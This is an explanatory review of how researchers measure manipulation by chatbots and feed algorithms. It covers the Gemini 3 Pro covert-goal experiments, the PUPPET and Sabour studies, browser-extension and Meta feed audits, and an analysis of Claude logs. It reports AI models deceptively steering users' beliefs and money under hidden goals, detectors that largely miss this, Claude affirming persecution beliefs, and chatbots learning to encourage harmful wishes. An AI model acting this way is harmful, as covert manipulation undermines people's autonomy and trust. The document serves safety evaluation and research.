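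Researchers should also report how many people quit each group. If 5% of participants abandon a neutral chatbot and 20% abandon a pushy one, those who stay with the pushy one are probably more tolerant of pressure. The groups are then no longer comparable, even though assignment was random.

### Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, a commercial model, using their own instructions and chat interface.

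About a third of the participants talked to a version of the model that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative cues ("explicit steering"). Another third talked to a version that had only the covert goal, and the rest read the one-sided cards. Each conversation lasted at least five exchanges.

In the policy task, the model argued for or against a proposal such as ending tax breaks for private schools. Participants could then sign a petition and give part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could stake a $1 bonus on their strategy. In the health task, they chose between two supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial pack. The campaign groups, funds and supplements didn't exist.

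The table shows odds ratios relative to the cards. An asterisk marks results whose 95% confidence interval includes 1.

| Outcome | Model's instructions | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief flip | Explicit steering | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Belief flip | Covert goal only | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79* |
| Belief strengthening | Explicit steering | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04* |
| Belief strengthening | Covert goal only | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
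| Commitment in principle | Explicit steering | 1.34 | 1.20* | 1.07* |
| Commitment in principle | Covert goal only | 1.25 | 1.16* | 1.05* |
| Commitment of money | Explicit steering | 1.25* | 1.52 | 1.16* |
| Commitment of money | Covert goal only | 1.25* | 1.38 | 1.02* |

The model changed people's stated beliefs more than their actions. In finance, explicit steering strengthened the beliefs of 49% of eligible people, compared with 17% for the cards. But 62% of people who talked to that model staked some of their bonus, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. Measuring only beliefs would have suggested a much larger effect.

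In health, the model with only a covert goal unexpectedly strengthened the beliefs of fewer eligible people than the cards did (50% compared with 58%, an odds ratio of 0.73). Participants rated this model's knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 in health, compared with 4.3 in policy, and found it very repetitive. The chatbot was worse at promoting a supplement than the unusually persuasive reviews on the cards, so the result doesn't mean that talking to a chatbot protects people from bad health advice.

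#### Cues and success

In the policy conversations, cues were more than three times as common with explicit steering as with a covert goal alone, but explicit steering brought no clear gain in success. Across all three domains, the two versions differed significantly in only 3 of 12 comparisons: belief strengthening in finance and both belief measures in health. No measure of behaviour differed significantly. Cue rates are available only for policy, so it's unclear whether cues explain the three differences.

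Akbulut and colleagues also had a language model play the participant in policy conversations. The cue rates were much higher.

| Model's instructions | Real participants | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit steering | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Covert goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Help the person decide | not tested | 1.9% |

The researchers think the rates differed mainly because simulated participants behave differently in conversation. Another possible reason, based on their appendix, is that they could prompt the model to be more aggressive than would have been acceptable with real people. Simulated participants produced the right order of the two versions but the wrong rates, so a company that relied on them might overestimate how often its product would try to manipulate people.

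#### Differences between countries

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The UK and the US differed from each other in only 5 of 12. (The text reports no difference in 9 of 14 comparisons, but the full list shows none in 7 of 12.) In policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but made more commitments.

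The tests don't show whether the model manipulated Indians more or less than other people, because they combine everyone in a country, including those who only read cards. A country could have a high donation rate because its people give readily to any campaign group. To find out whether the model's effect differs, researchers would have to calculate the gap between the model group and the card group within each country, then compare the gaps. The materials also differed. Indian participants discussed farm subsidies, for example, and Americans discussed work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The results are still a good reason to test in more than one country, since even the outcome measures seem to work differently in different places.

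#### Use in testing before release

Google DeepMind uses these experiments in its safety testing, including its testing of Gemini 3 Pro. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) explains that the company has added an exploratory "critical capability level" for manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The level is meant to identify models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm.

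It isn't obvious how to get from the odds ratios to such a level. A company can't infer from an odds ratio of 1.52 for staking a $1 bonus whether a fraudster could use the model to empty someone's savings account. King describes the method as a toolkit for measuring manipulation in the real world, but also notes that behaviour in the lab doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. It is safer to rely on the caveat. The method seems most useful for comparing models, since a new model that does far better than its predecessor on the same tasks deserves a closer look before release. The company has published the materials, so outsiders can make such comparisons too.

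Akbulut and colleagues list several limitations of their study. They studied one person at a time, so the results provide little evidence about the manipulation of groups. They used text without voice or video. They didn't tailor the manipulation attempts closely to individuals or aim them at vulnerable people. They also left out mental health, companionship and romance, where people may be particularly easy to influence.

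### Smaller studies with hidden goals

Two smaller studies used different baselines and stakes. *The Hidden Puppet Master* presents one of them, along with a dataset and taxonomy called PUPPET.

| | Akbulut and colleagues | Sabour and colleagues | *The Hidden Puppet Master* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10,101 | 233 | 1,035 |
| Model | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Topic | A policy, investment or supplement | An imaginary person's problem | An everyday question that the participant picked |
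| Baseline | One-sided cards | An agent that tries to help | An agent without a hidden incentive |
| Stakes | A small bonus | None | None |

Sabour and colleagues asked people to imagine situations such as buying a fitness tracker or falling out with a close friend. Under their instructions, the manipulative agents earned 100 points for steering the person to one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. They also received the person's answers to a personality test. Satisfaction ratings were a poor way to detect the manipulation. In the financial problems, 87% of participants who faced the agent with only a hidden goal found it helpful, as did 79% of those who faced the agent with added psychological strategies.

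Neither this study nor the policy experiments detected a benefit from adding tactics to a hidden goal. The policy result is more informative because those experiments had roughly 500 eligible people per version, enough for a good chance of detecting a difference of about 9 percentage points in belief flips. The smaller study needed a difference about twice that size.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* recruited people in the US and the UK and varied whether the agent had a harmful hidden incentive, a prosocial one or none, and whether it knew the participant's profile. Someone who wrote that she felt lonely might meet an agent that encouraged her to rely on AI, or one that encouraged her to become more independent. Both agents concealed their aim. Including the prosocial agent is useful because it separates the effect of a hidden aim from the effect of a harmful one.

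Beliefs rose by an average of 3.3 points out of 100. The median change was close to zero and the standard deviation was about 22 points, so the typical person's belief hardly changed, though some people's changed a lot. The researchers then scored every conversation with existing tools for detecting manipulation or unethical persuasion. Of nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated with the size of the belief shift. The correlation was 0.137, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation between people.

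Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict each person's final belief, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual shifts. According to the abstract, the models underestimated people's shifts, but two of the four clearly overestimated the average shift. Part of the models' success may come from seeing each person's starting score, since someone who starts at 95 has much more room to fall than to rise. A fair test would check how well the starting score alone predicts the shift.

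The way shifts were measured may also partly explain the detectors' poor results. The detectors had to predict the size of a shift regardless of direction, so someone who moved ten points away from the agent's goal counted the same as someone who moved ten points towards it. People also give slightly different answers when they rate the same statement twice, and no analysis of the conversation could predict that. Even so, the result is consistent with the weak link between cues and success in the Gemini study. Detectors can help researchers find conversations worth reading, but researchers still have to ask participants about their views.

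### What a large persuasion study adds

Some questions need far more participants than any of these studies had. Suppose researchers want to test whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it is given a person's age, job and politics. If belief shifts have a standard deviation of 25 points and this information adds 1 point to the average shift, they need about 9,800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

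Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran large-scale persuasion experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, persuasion depended mainly on how rich in facts the model's replies were, and personalisation had only a small effect. Matz and colleagues (2024) had found that messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. The two teams defined personalisation differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Scale helps here because researchers can conclude that an effect is small, rather than only that they failed to find one.

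But these results are about persuasion, and facts can persuade people without manipulating them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that prompting and further training can make models more persuasive while sometimes making them less accurate. A persuasion study's results can therefore include the effects of manipulation, but the average effect doesn't show how much of the influence was manipulative.

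The same caution applies to the Gemini experiments, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy. That distinction matters when a headline says that an AI system "manipulated" thousands of people.

### Why a result may not apply outside the lab

The invented stakes are a weakness. Someone who chooses a weight-loss drug for an imaginary person loses nothing by following bad advice, and following it is the quickest way to finish. If her own health were at risk, she might check the claims more carefully, but she might also be more frightened and so easier to manipulate with fear. Low stakes can therefore make an effect look too large or too small. Small real payments, like those in the Gemini experiments, are better than none, but most people would think harder about their pension than about a small payment.

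Participants are also working for pay. They may be used to experiments and suspicious of unlikely stories, or unusually cooperative because they want the researchers to approve their work. Sabour and colleagues promised a bonus to the top 10% of participants, judged partly on the quality of their dialogue, which may have encouraged people to engage with an agent they would otherwise have ignored. Although randomisation makes the groups comparable with each other, they may still differ from the people who will use a product.

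A participant who rates a statement, talks to a chatbot about it and then rates it again can easily suspect that the researchers expect a change, and she may supply one to be helpful. Psychologists call this a demand effect, and it is a particular problem for studies of warnings. In the main DISARM experiment, Smith and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. For some of them, the interface identified and explained the chatbot's tactics during the conversation. These people shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's goal. The disclosures may have helped them resist, but they also made it clear what a sensible participant should do.

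Researchers can reduce this problem by including questions on unrelated topics and by measuring a choice as well as a rating. They can also ask at the end what people thought the study was about, and check whether the effect is just as large among those who guessed wrong. What people report can also differ from what they do. Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked 150 people to flag manipulative replies as they worked with a chatbot, and 80% flagged none. Brief warnings at the right moment reduced how often people followed the chatbot's slanted recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%, but did not detectably change what people reported noticing. A study that uses only one of these measures could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

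Most of these studies also consist of one short session. *The Hidden Puppet Master* points out that real manipulation may develop over months, as a system stores more information about a user and the user comes to trust it. A single session may also overstate the effect if people follow the chatbot's suggestion that day but forget its argument by the following week.

The last limitation is that the model pursued a goal because its instructions contained one in the studies by Akbulut and colleagues and Sabour and colleagues, and in the PUPPET conditions with a hidden incentive. Like lab simulations with instructed agents, these experiments show what someone could deliberately do with the model, but little about what it does without such instructions. The closest evidence in the Gemini study comes from a condition where the model was instructed to help a simulated person decide, and 1.9% of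 its replies contained a cue. A company can therefore use large effects under explicit steering to assess misuse, but not to estimate how the model affects its ordinary customers.

### Misleading people without harming them

Researchers studying chatbots with hidden goals can't get fully informed consent from participants, because disclosing the goal would mean it was no longer hidden. They also can't let the deception cause serious harm. Akbulut and colleagues say that inducing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, so they looked for small, apparent harms that might indicate larger ones.

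#### Consent

Researchers can mislead participants to different degrees. Sabour and colleagues described their study as research on personalised AI help with decisions, which was true but incomplete. Akbulut and colleagues went further by telling people in the finance task that they were testing an investment platform and inviting people in the policy task to donate to campaign groups that didn't exist. Participants weren't allowed to leave the browser window, so they couldn't look the groups up. A team that uses a story like this should pay everyone the full bonus afterwards, including those who thought they had given it away.

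PUPPET treats its experiment as "authorised deception", which usually means that people agree in advance to take part in a study that may mislead them, without learning how. This respects participants more than a false story does, but it can also make them suspicious of everything the chatbot says. To choose between the two, researchers can describe the whole study, including the deception, to a separate group of similar people and ask whether they would have agreed to take part. If many say no, the researchers should change the design.

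#### Keeping the stakes low

All three studies limited the potential harm to participants. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary problems and avoided traumatic ones. *The Hidden Puppet Master* excluded topics such as self-harm and crime. In the Gemini experiments, participants risked at most a few dollars.

Inventing the product protects people better than a small payment does. If a chatbot persuades someone to prefer a supplement that doesn't exist, the belief becomes harmless as soon as she learns that the supplement was invented. The policy participants, however, discussed real questions, such as whether police should use live facial recognition, and some of them changed sides after talking to a model that was trying to manipulate them. Some PUPPET participants rated statements such as whether companies generally act in users' best interests. Beliefs like these can affect how people vote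 or what they buy, so these studies depend much more on a good debriefing.

#### Turning away vulnerable people

Sabour and colleagues excluded people who reported a mental or physical illness. This is hard to object to, but it removes some of the people whom manipulation might hurt most. Among the remaining participants, those with lower self-esteem tended to make more harmful choices in the financial tasks. The team tested many traits, so this link may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with the concern that manipulation hurts vulnerable people more. A null result in resilient volunteers can't show that a system is safe for someone in a crisis.

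Recruiting vulnerable people and manipulating them would be unacceptable, so researchers can use simulated users for the most dangerous tactics, or measure vulnerability within a healthy sample and see whether manipulation has a larger effect on the more vulnerable participants. They can also test protection instead of harm. For example, they could give everyone a safe chatbot and see whether a warning helps lonely people as much as others. King says that Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test topics with higher stakes, such as deeply held personal beliefs. That would make the results more relevant, but mistakes would do more damage.

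#### Debriefing and checking that it worked

Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video, a written explanation and a mandatory quiz. Sabour and colleagues told people which option was best in each problem and why the others could be harmful. In the PUPPET experiment, people learned which hidden incentive their agent had. The quiz is an especially good idea because people who want to finish and get paid may skip a page of text. People who quit halfway need the explanation too, so the researchers should be able to contact them through the recruitment platform.

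Someone who passes the quiz has understood the explanation, but her belief may not have returned to where it was. The study of warnings found that what people notice doesn't always match what they do. She may also remember the chatbot's argument long after she has forgotten that it was one-sided. *The Hidden Puppet Master* cites research by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. That change was beneficial, but a harmful one might last as well.

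So researchers should measure the belief again after the debriefing. Akbulut and colleagues don't report having done this. Suppose support for a policy averages 40 points before the conversation, 55 after it and 43 after the debriefing. In a comparison group that never met the chatbot, it goes from 40 to 41 and stays there. The remaining effect is

(43 − 40) − (41 − 40) = 2 points

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't prove the effect has gone, because a small study might miss it. The team should decide beforehand how large a remaining effect would be acceptable, then test whether the actual effect is smaller. With a standard deviation of 25 points, showing that the effect is below 5 points takes about 430 people per group. Some people who have just learned they were fooled will also say they have changed back, whether or not they have. A second check a few weeks later, presented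 as an ordinary survey, would be more convincing, provided people agreed to further contact.

If the effect persists, the researchers need to counter it, for example by showing people the best arguments for the other side or letting them talk to a chatbot that discusses both sides openly. It makes sense to test this on the first 100 participants and stop if it fails, rather than discover the problem after 10,000.

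An ethics committee should review the plan before the study starts. Google DeepMind's own committee, chaired by independent academics, reviewed the Gemini experiments. The University of Hong Kong reviewed the study by Sabour and colleagues. When a company's own committee approves a test of the company's product, publishing the full instructions and debriefing materials is especially important, because it lets outsiders judge whether participants were treated fairly.

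### What it costs

Participants' time is usually the largest direct cost. If 1,000 people take part for 20 minutes each at $12 an hour, the team pays

1,000 × (20 ÷ 60) × $12 = $4,000

before the recruitment platform's fees. A $3 bonus for everyone adds $3,000, and a five-minute follow-up adds up to $1,000. If the platform charged 30% on top, for example, the total would be $10,400. The chatbot costs little by comparison. The 1,000 simulated dialogues priced earlier came to $116, and here people write half of the messages.

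The budget can depend more on the required precision than on the hourly rate. At $4 per person, detecting a 5-point difference in belief shift between two versions of a chatbot costs about $3,100, while detecting a 2-point difference costs about $19,600. Each additional baseline requires another group of participants.

If the debriefing takes 3 of the 20 minutes, it accounts for $600 of the $4,000, but the study isn't acceptable without it. Longer studies cost much more. Ten sessions over ten weeks would raise the basic cost for 1,000 people to $40,000, even if nobody dropped out. This probably helps to explain why so much of the evidence comes from people who had only just started using the chatbot.

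## Live audits: deployed system, real users

A live audit follows people who already use the product in their own lives, so it can show the effects of a year with a chatbot, which a study of people who have used it for 15 minutes can't. But researchers give up a lot of control, and they usually can't choose what the system shows or says.

### Five forms and what each one assumes

Live audits differ mainly in who decides what a user sees.

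| Form | What researchers control | What a causal claim assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's logs | Only the analysis | Users with more and less exposure would otherwise have turned out alike |
| Donated data | Whom they invite and what they ask | The same, and that donors resemble other users |
| Encouragement to change a setting | Who receives the encouragement | The encouragement works only through the setting |
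| Browser tools | What consenting users see in one browser | The tool changes only the intended content, and users don't see the original elsewhere |
| Experiments with or by the provider | Whatever the provider allows | The groups don't affect each other, and the system stays comparable throughout |

Researchers with access to **the provider's logs** pick a period, define the exposure and the outcome, label a sample of conversations and compare users. Suppose people who receive guilt appeals from a companion app stay ten minutes longer than people who don't. The appeals may cause the longer stays, or the app may produce appeals mostly for people who are already attached to it. Comparing the same person on different nights removes stable differences between people, but that person may still have been lonelier on the nights with guilt appeals.

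Chatbots offer a better option because they usually generate text partly at random. A provider could take a real conversation up to the user's goodbye, have the same version of the model answer it 100 times and count the answers that contain a guilt appeal. If 30 do, the user had roughly a 30% chance of getting one, and whether she did was random. Among users with the same chance, comparing those who got a guilt appeal with those who didn't comes close to an experiment, without exposing anyone to anything new. The comparison is weaker if answers with guilt appeals also tend to be longer or warmer. Outsiders can rarely do this because they don't have the app's hidden instructions or old versions of the model.

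To collect **donated data**, researchers recruit users and ask them to export their records or install a tool that collects them. Users can remove anything they want to keep private, and they also answer a survey. Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025), in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*, note that Europeans can use their data protection rights to get these records from a company. The drawbacks they list are biased samples, privacy risks and the lack of a standard format. Chat records are especially sensitive because people tell AI companions about their partners and friends, who haven't agreed to the donation.

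Both forms are good at describing what a system shows but much weaker at explaining why. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023) found that Twitter's algorithm strongly demoted tweets with no likes, with an amplification of −88%. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* reports that X's feed amplifies posts that conflict with many users' own values, especially Democrats' values. One possible reason is that Democrats reply to such posts to object, and the algorithm then shows them more. According to the paper, this explanation still needs to be tested in an experiment.

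**Encouragement** needs no special access. Researchers survey users, randomly assign each one to a setting the product already offers, pay or remind them to stay on it, check whether they did, and survey them again. Both groups should receive equally neutral messages, because an invitation to turn off a companion app's memory that also warns about manipulation could make people more guarded even if they never change the setting.

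A **browser tool** sits between the platform and the user. After participants consent and install it, the tool records a few days of ordinary use, then hides, moves or adds posts for a randomly chosen group. Afterwards, the researchers survey all the participants, and the participants remove the tool. The method suits feeds that people read on a computer, but is less suitable for companion apps if people mostly use them on their phones.

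In **an experiment with the provider**, the company's own software assigns users to groups and changes the real system. This permits the largest samples and the most precise changes. On a social network, though, users in one group may read posts written by users in the other, which makes the groups more alike and the measured effect smaller.

### What engagement ranking selects

A feed may be full of angry posts because of the ranking or because the user follows angry people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, separated these two causes for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. At the same moment, the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts that person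 followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without labels showing which feed each came from.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). These figures compare reactions to individual tweets, collected in a single survey, so they don't show a lasting change in anyone's opinion of the other side.

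Of the feed studies here, this one comes closest to the question of manipulation because it also asked users what they wanted. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had selected. This is consistent with the worry that engagement ranking exploits reactions people don't endorse on reflection, but it doesn't prove it, since people may tell researchers they want more serious material than they really do.

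The researchers also built an exploratory third feed from the tweets each person said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that matched the reader's views. The journal version, by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), reports the same central finding.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

To learn whether such posts change people over days, researchers have to vary how many of the posts each person sees. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X without the company's help in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). They recruited Democrats and Republicans in the summer before the 2024 election, and 1,256 completed the study. For the first three days, a browser extension recorded data without changing the feeds. For the next seven, it reranked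 the feeds of the treatment groups.

A language model scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. In one experiment the extension pushed all hostile posts far down the feed, and in the other it inserted extra ones from other participants' feeds at random positions. Each experiment had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

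| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Posts moved per person per day | 85 down (median 22) | 11 up (median 5) |
| Warmth towards the other party, survey afterwards | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger, reported in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |

The outcomes are measured on scales from 0 to 100. Piccardi and colleagues compare the shifts in warmth to about three years of change in American society, which makes them sound large. The estimates are rough, and the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice the estimate. The effects on anger and sadness did not show up in the survey after the experiment.

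In the survey afterwards, 74% of participants said they had not noticed any impact on their experience, so they were probably not just giving the researchers the expected answer. But participants had agreed to use X daily and only in a browser, and the researchers had screened out people who saw little political content. The effect may be smaller for people who use X on their phones and mostly read about other topics, such as football.

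This is evidence of influence, though not necessarily of manipulation. Reading hostile posts made people colder towards their opponents, but a post can do that by stating an unpleasant truth, and the study didn't separate honest posts from misleading ones. The researchers also tested a change they had designed themselves, so the results show the effect of a kind of content and give only indirect evidence of how X's own ranking affects people compared with another ranking.

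Engagement did not change significantly in either experiment. This matters for the incentive to manipulate, because a platform loses little by demoting hostile posts if they don't keep people on the site. However, the sample may have been too small to detect a modest drop in engagement. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) presents another browser-extension study, designed to estimate the effect of toxic posts on engagement and users' welfare.

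### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The third experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), tested X's own ranking algorithm. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users to use either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. Before the study, 76% had used the algorithmic feed, so some participants switched to it, some switched away from it, and the rest kept their existing feed as comparison groups.

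The table gives the effects in standard deviations. An asterisk marks results whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06* |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04* |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00* |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01* |
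| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00* | 0.00* |

Among the people who switched to the algorithmic feed, 41% viewed Ukraine's president negatively, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and political activists and demoted news organisations. People who switched it on were more likely to start following conservative accounts (12% compared with 8%). People who follow an activist keep seeing the activist's posts after returning to the chronological feed, so turning off the algorithm doesn't restore the feed they would have had without it. This would explain why switching the algorithm on matters when switching it off doesn't.

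The explanation is plausible, but randomisation doesn't fully support it. Participants had chosen their original feed, so those who switched from the chronological feed differed from those who switched to it. People who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but the groups could also differ in unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

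This study also found influence of a politically important kind. Participants knew which feed they were using, but probably not how it chose posts, and the study wasn't designed to show whether the posts persuaded them with good reasons. Carroll and colleagues suggest getting closer to measuring manipulation by asking people beforehand how they would want to use the platform, and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. A user who wanted to follow the news might end up following activists, and there is more reason to suspect manipulation if they are dismayed by this than if they are pleased. The test is incomplete because successful manipulation could also change what people approve of.

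Two of the experiments on X got different results for hostility between parties. Piccardi and colleagues changed it in a week with a browser extension that targeted hostile posts, while seven weeks of X's algorithm did not change it. These results could both be right, because switching feeds changes hundreds of things at once, including the amount of entertainment. A null result for the whole algorithm therefore can't rule out that one part of it is harmful.

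### When the platform changes during the study

The best-known null results come from studies that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. In one, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. Users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

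One reason for caution, suggested by the findings on X, is that most of these users had already received algorithmic recommendations for years. Another is that Meta changed its system during the experiment. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that from early November 2020 Meta had introduced 63 emergency measures to make unreliable news less visible around the election. They found that users viewed such news at least 24% less. For part of the study, the group that kept the "normal" algorithm therefore had one that showed less unreliable news than usual.

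Suppose Facebook's ordinary ranking moved an attitude by 4 points compared with a chronological feed, and the emergency ranking moved it by only 1. If each ran for half of the experiment and the effects averaged out, the measured effect would be 2.5 points. That would be accurate for those three months but too low for an ordinary year. Measures that reduce sharing across the whole platform also reach the chronological group, which complicates the comparison further. The experiment therefore can't show whether the ordinary algorithm had an effect.

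Randomisation doesn't solve the problem of the system changing during a study, because it makes the groups comparable with each other but not with groups studied at other times. Researchers who work with a provider should get a dated list of changes to the system. Independent researchers can record what both groups see throughout the study and look for sudden changes. Surveying people several times also helps, because a single survey at the end can't show whether the effect changed when the system did.

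### When people don't do what they were assigned to do

In a lab, everyone assigned to a chatbot talks to it. In the field, many people ignore the request. Suppose researchers ask a random half of a companion app's users to turn off its notifications, and only 40% of them do. Nobody in the other half turns them off. If doing so lowers dependence on the app by 5 points, the average difference between the two halves is

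0.40 × 5 = 2 points

This is the effect of being asked. To recover the effect on the people who made the change, divide by the difference in how many made it:

2 ÷ 0.40 = 5 points

The division restores the estimate but not the precision. The sample has to be large enough to detect 2 points instead of 5, so it has to grow by a factor of

1 ÷ 0.40² = 6.25

With a standard deviation of 25 points, the study needs about 2,450 people per group instead of 392. If 10% of the comparison group turn off their notifications on their own, the difference in behaviour between the groups falls to 30 percentage points and the visible effect to 1.5 points. The sample then has to be about 11 times the original 392 per group.

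Comparing the people who followed the instruction with everyone else loses the benefit of randomisation, because people who readily turn off notifications were probably less attached to the app to begin with. For the same reason, the 5 points apply only to people who change the setting when asked. The most dependent users may refuse, and they might matter most in a study of manipulation.

On X, 85% of participants said they mostly or always stuck to their assigned feed. Those who didn't comply may have used the other feed, which would make the two groups' actual feed use more similar. If they did, and the compliance rate was the same in both groups, actual use differed by 85 − 15 = 70 percentage points, and an effect of 0.12 standard deviations corresponds to about 0.17 among people who complied. Gauthier and colleagues describe their own two sets of estimates as very similar. Software confirmed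 89% compliance among the minority who installed an extension, though people willing to install one may be more conscientious.

High compliance was fairly cheap. Participants got $0.50 for the first survey and $2.50 for staying on their feed and completing the second, or about $15,000 in total for everyone who finished, before the survey company's fees. Researchers who ask for a harder change, such as giving up a companion for a month, would have to pay more per person and still expect more people to drop out.

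### Chatbots over weeks and in the logs

Long experiments with chatbots are newer. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

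The main finding was that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. But this is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The results of the randomised comparisons were less clear. For example, voice initially seemed to leave people less lonely and dependent than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

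The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would have been without it. The researchers split 981 people across three versions, about 327 each, which is enough to detect differences of about 0.22 standard deviations, or possibly smaller ones after adjusting for people's starting scores. They also configured the engaging voice themselves, which makes the study partly like a lab user study. It concerns influence rather than manipulation, because they didn't vary guilt appeals or any other manipulative cue.

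Developers can look for such cues in far more real conversations than outsiders can. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used privacy-preserving automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's view of reality, replace her value judgements or lead her to act against her values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but the rate was higher in personal areas such as relationships. In some severe cases, Claude affirmed a user's belief that she was being persecuted. In others, it wrote complete messages to a partner or relative, which the user seemed to send unchanged.

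This is closer to manipulation than the experiment with ChatGPT, because it concerns how people form their judgements. Still, the analysis measures only the potential for harm. It has no comparison group, and researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone would have believed without the chatbot. Some users asked for exactly this kind of help, so "manipulation" is an odd word for those cases. Anthropic was also studying its own product. The results are more credible because they are unflattering, but outsiders can't check the labels against the conversations.

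Users gave the more worrying exchanges higher-than-average ratings. The simulated chatbots of Williams and colleagues learned to encourage harmful wishes under the same condition, which is a reason not to train on ratings alone. The ratings don't show that such training caused the pattern in Claude.

The two methods would be more useful together. A developer could find a worrying pattern in its logs, randomly assign some consenting users to a version that avoids it, and ask both groups about their beliefs and relationships a few months later. The experiment wouldn't expose users to any additional manipulation, since the comparison group would keep the product they already had.

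### Who gets access, and on whose terms

Platforms run experiments on their users all the time. Condom-Tibau and colleagues note that platforms typically don't disclose these experiments, and that collaborations with academics are rare, ad hoc and highly selective. Publishing some of the code doesn't replace access to the platform. When Twitter released parts of its algorithm in 2023, Carroll and colleagues observed, it left out the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the system ranks posts.

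A provider can influence a study without falsifying anything by choosing the question, declining to measure the most damaging outcome, supplying only averages, or delaying publication. It can also run ten studies and agree to publish only the three reassuring ones, which could mislead readers as a set even if each one is correct.

The Meta studies had strong protections against some of this. The academics took no payment from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers. But Meta's employees handled the raw data, and the company knew its own systems far better than its partners did. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an independent observer, judged the research rigorous and trustworthy. But in *Science* in 2023, he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and concluded that it shouldn't be a model for future collaborations.

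Before starting, academics should get at least these terms in writing:

- the right to publish whatever the result, with a short fixed period for the company to check for private data
- access to individual records, or an outside auditor who can rerun the analysis on them
- a dated record of changes to the system
- a public list of every study agreed under the partnership, including abandoned ones

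Working independently avoids the conflict of interest but makes the results less precise. Gauthier and colleagues mostly had to rely on what participants said about their feed settings, and their sample was too small to examine subgroups reliably.

#### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from very large online platforms and search engines, so they no longer depend entirely on the companies' goodwill. These are designated services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. As Panigutti and colleagues describe, independent researchers can get publicly accessible data under Article 40(12), and vetted researchers can request non-public data under Article 40(4) to study systemic risks such as harm to minors, mental health or elections.

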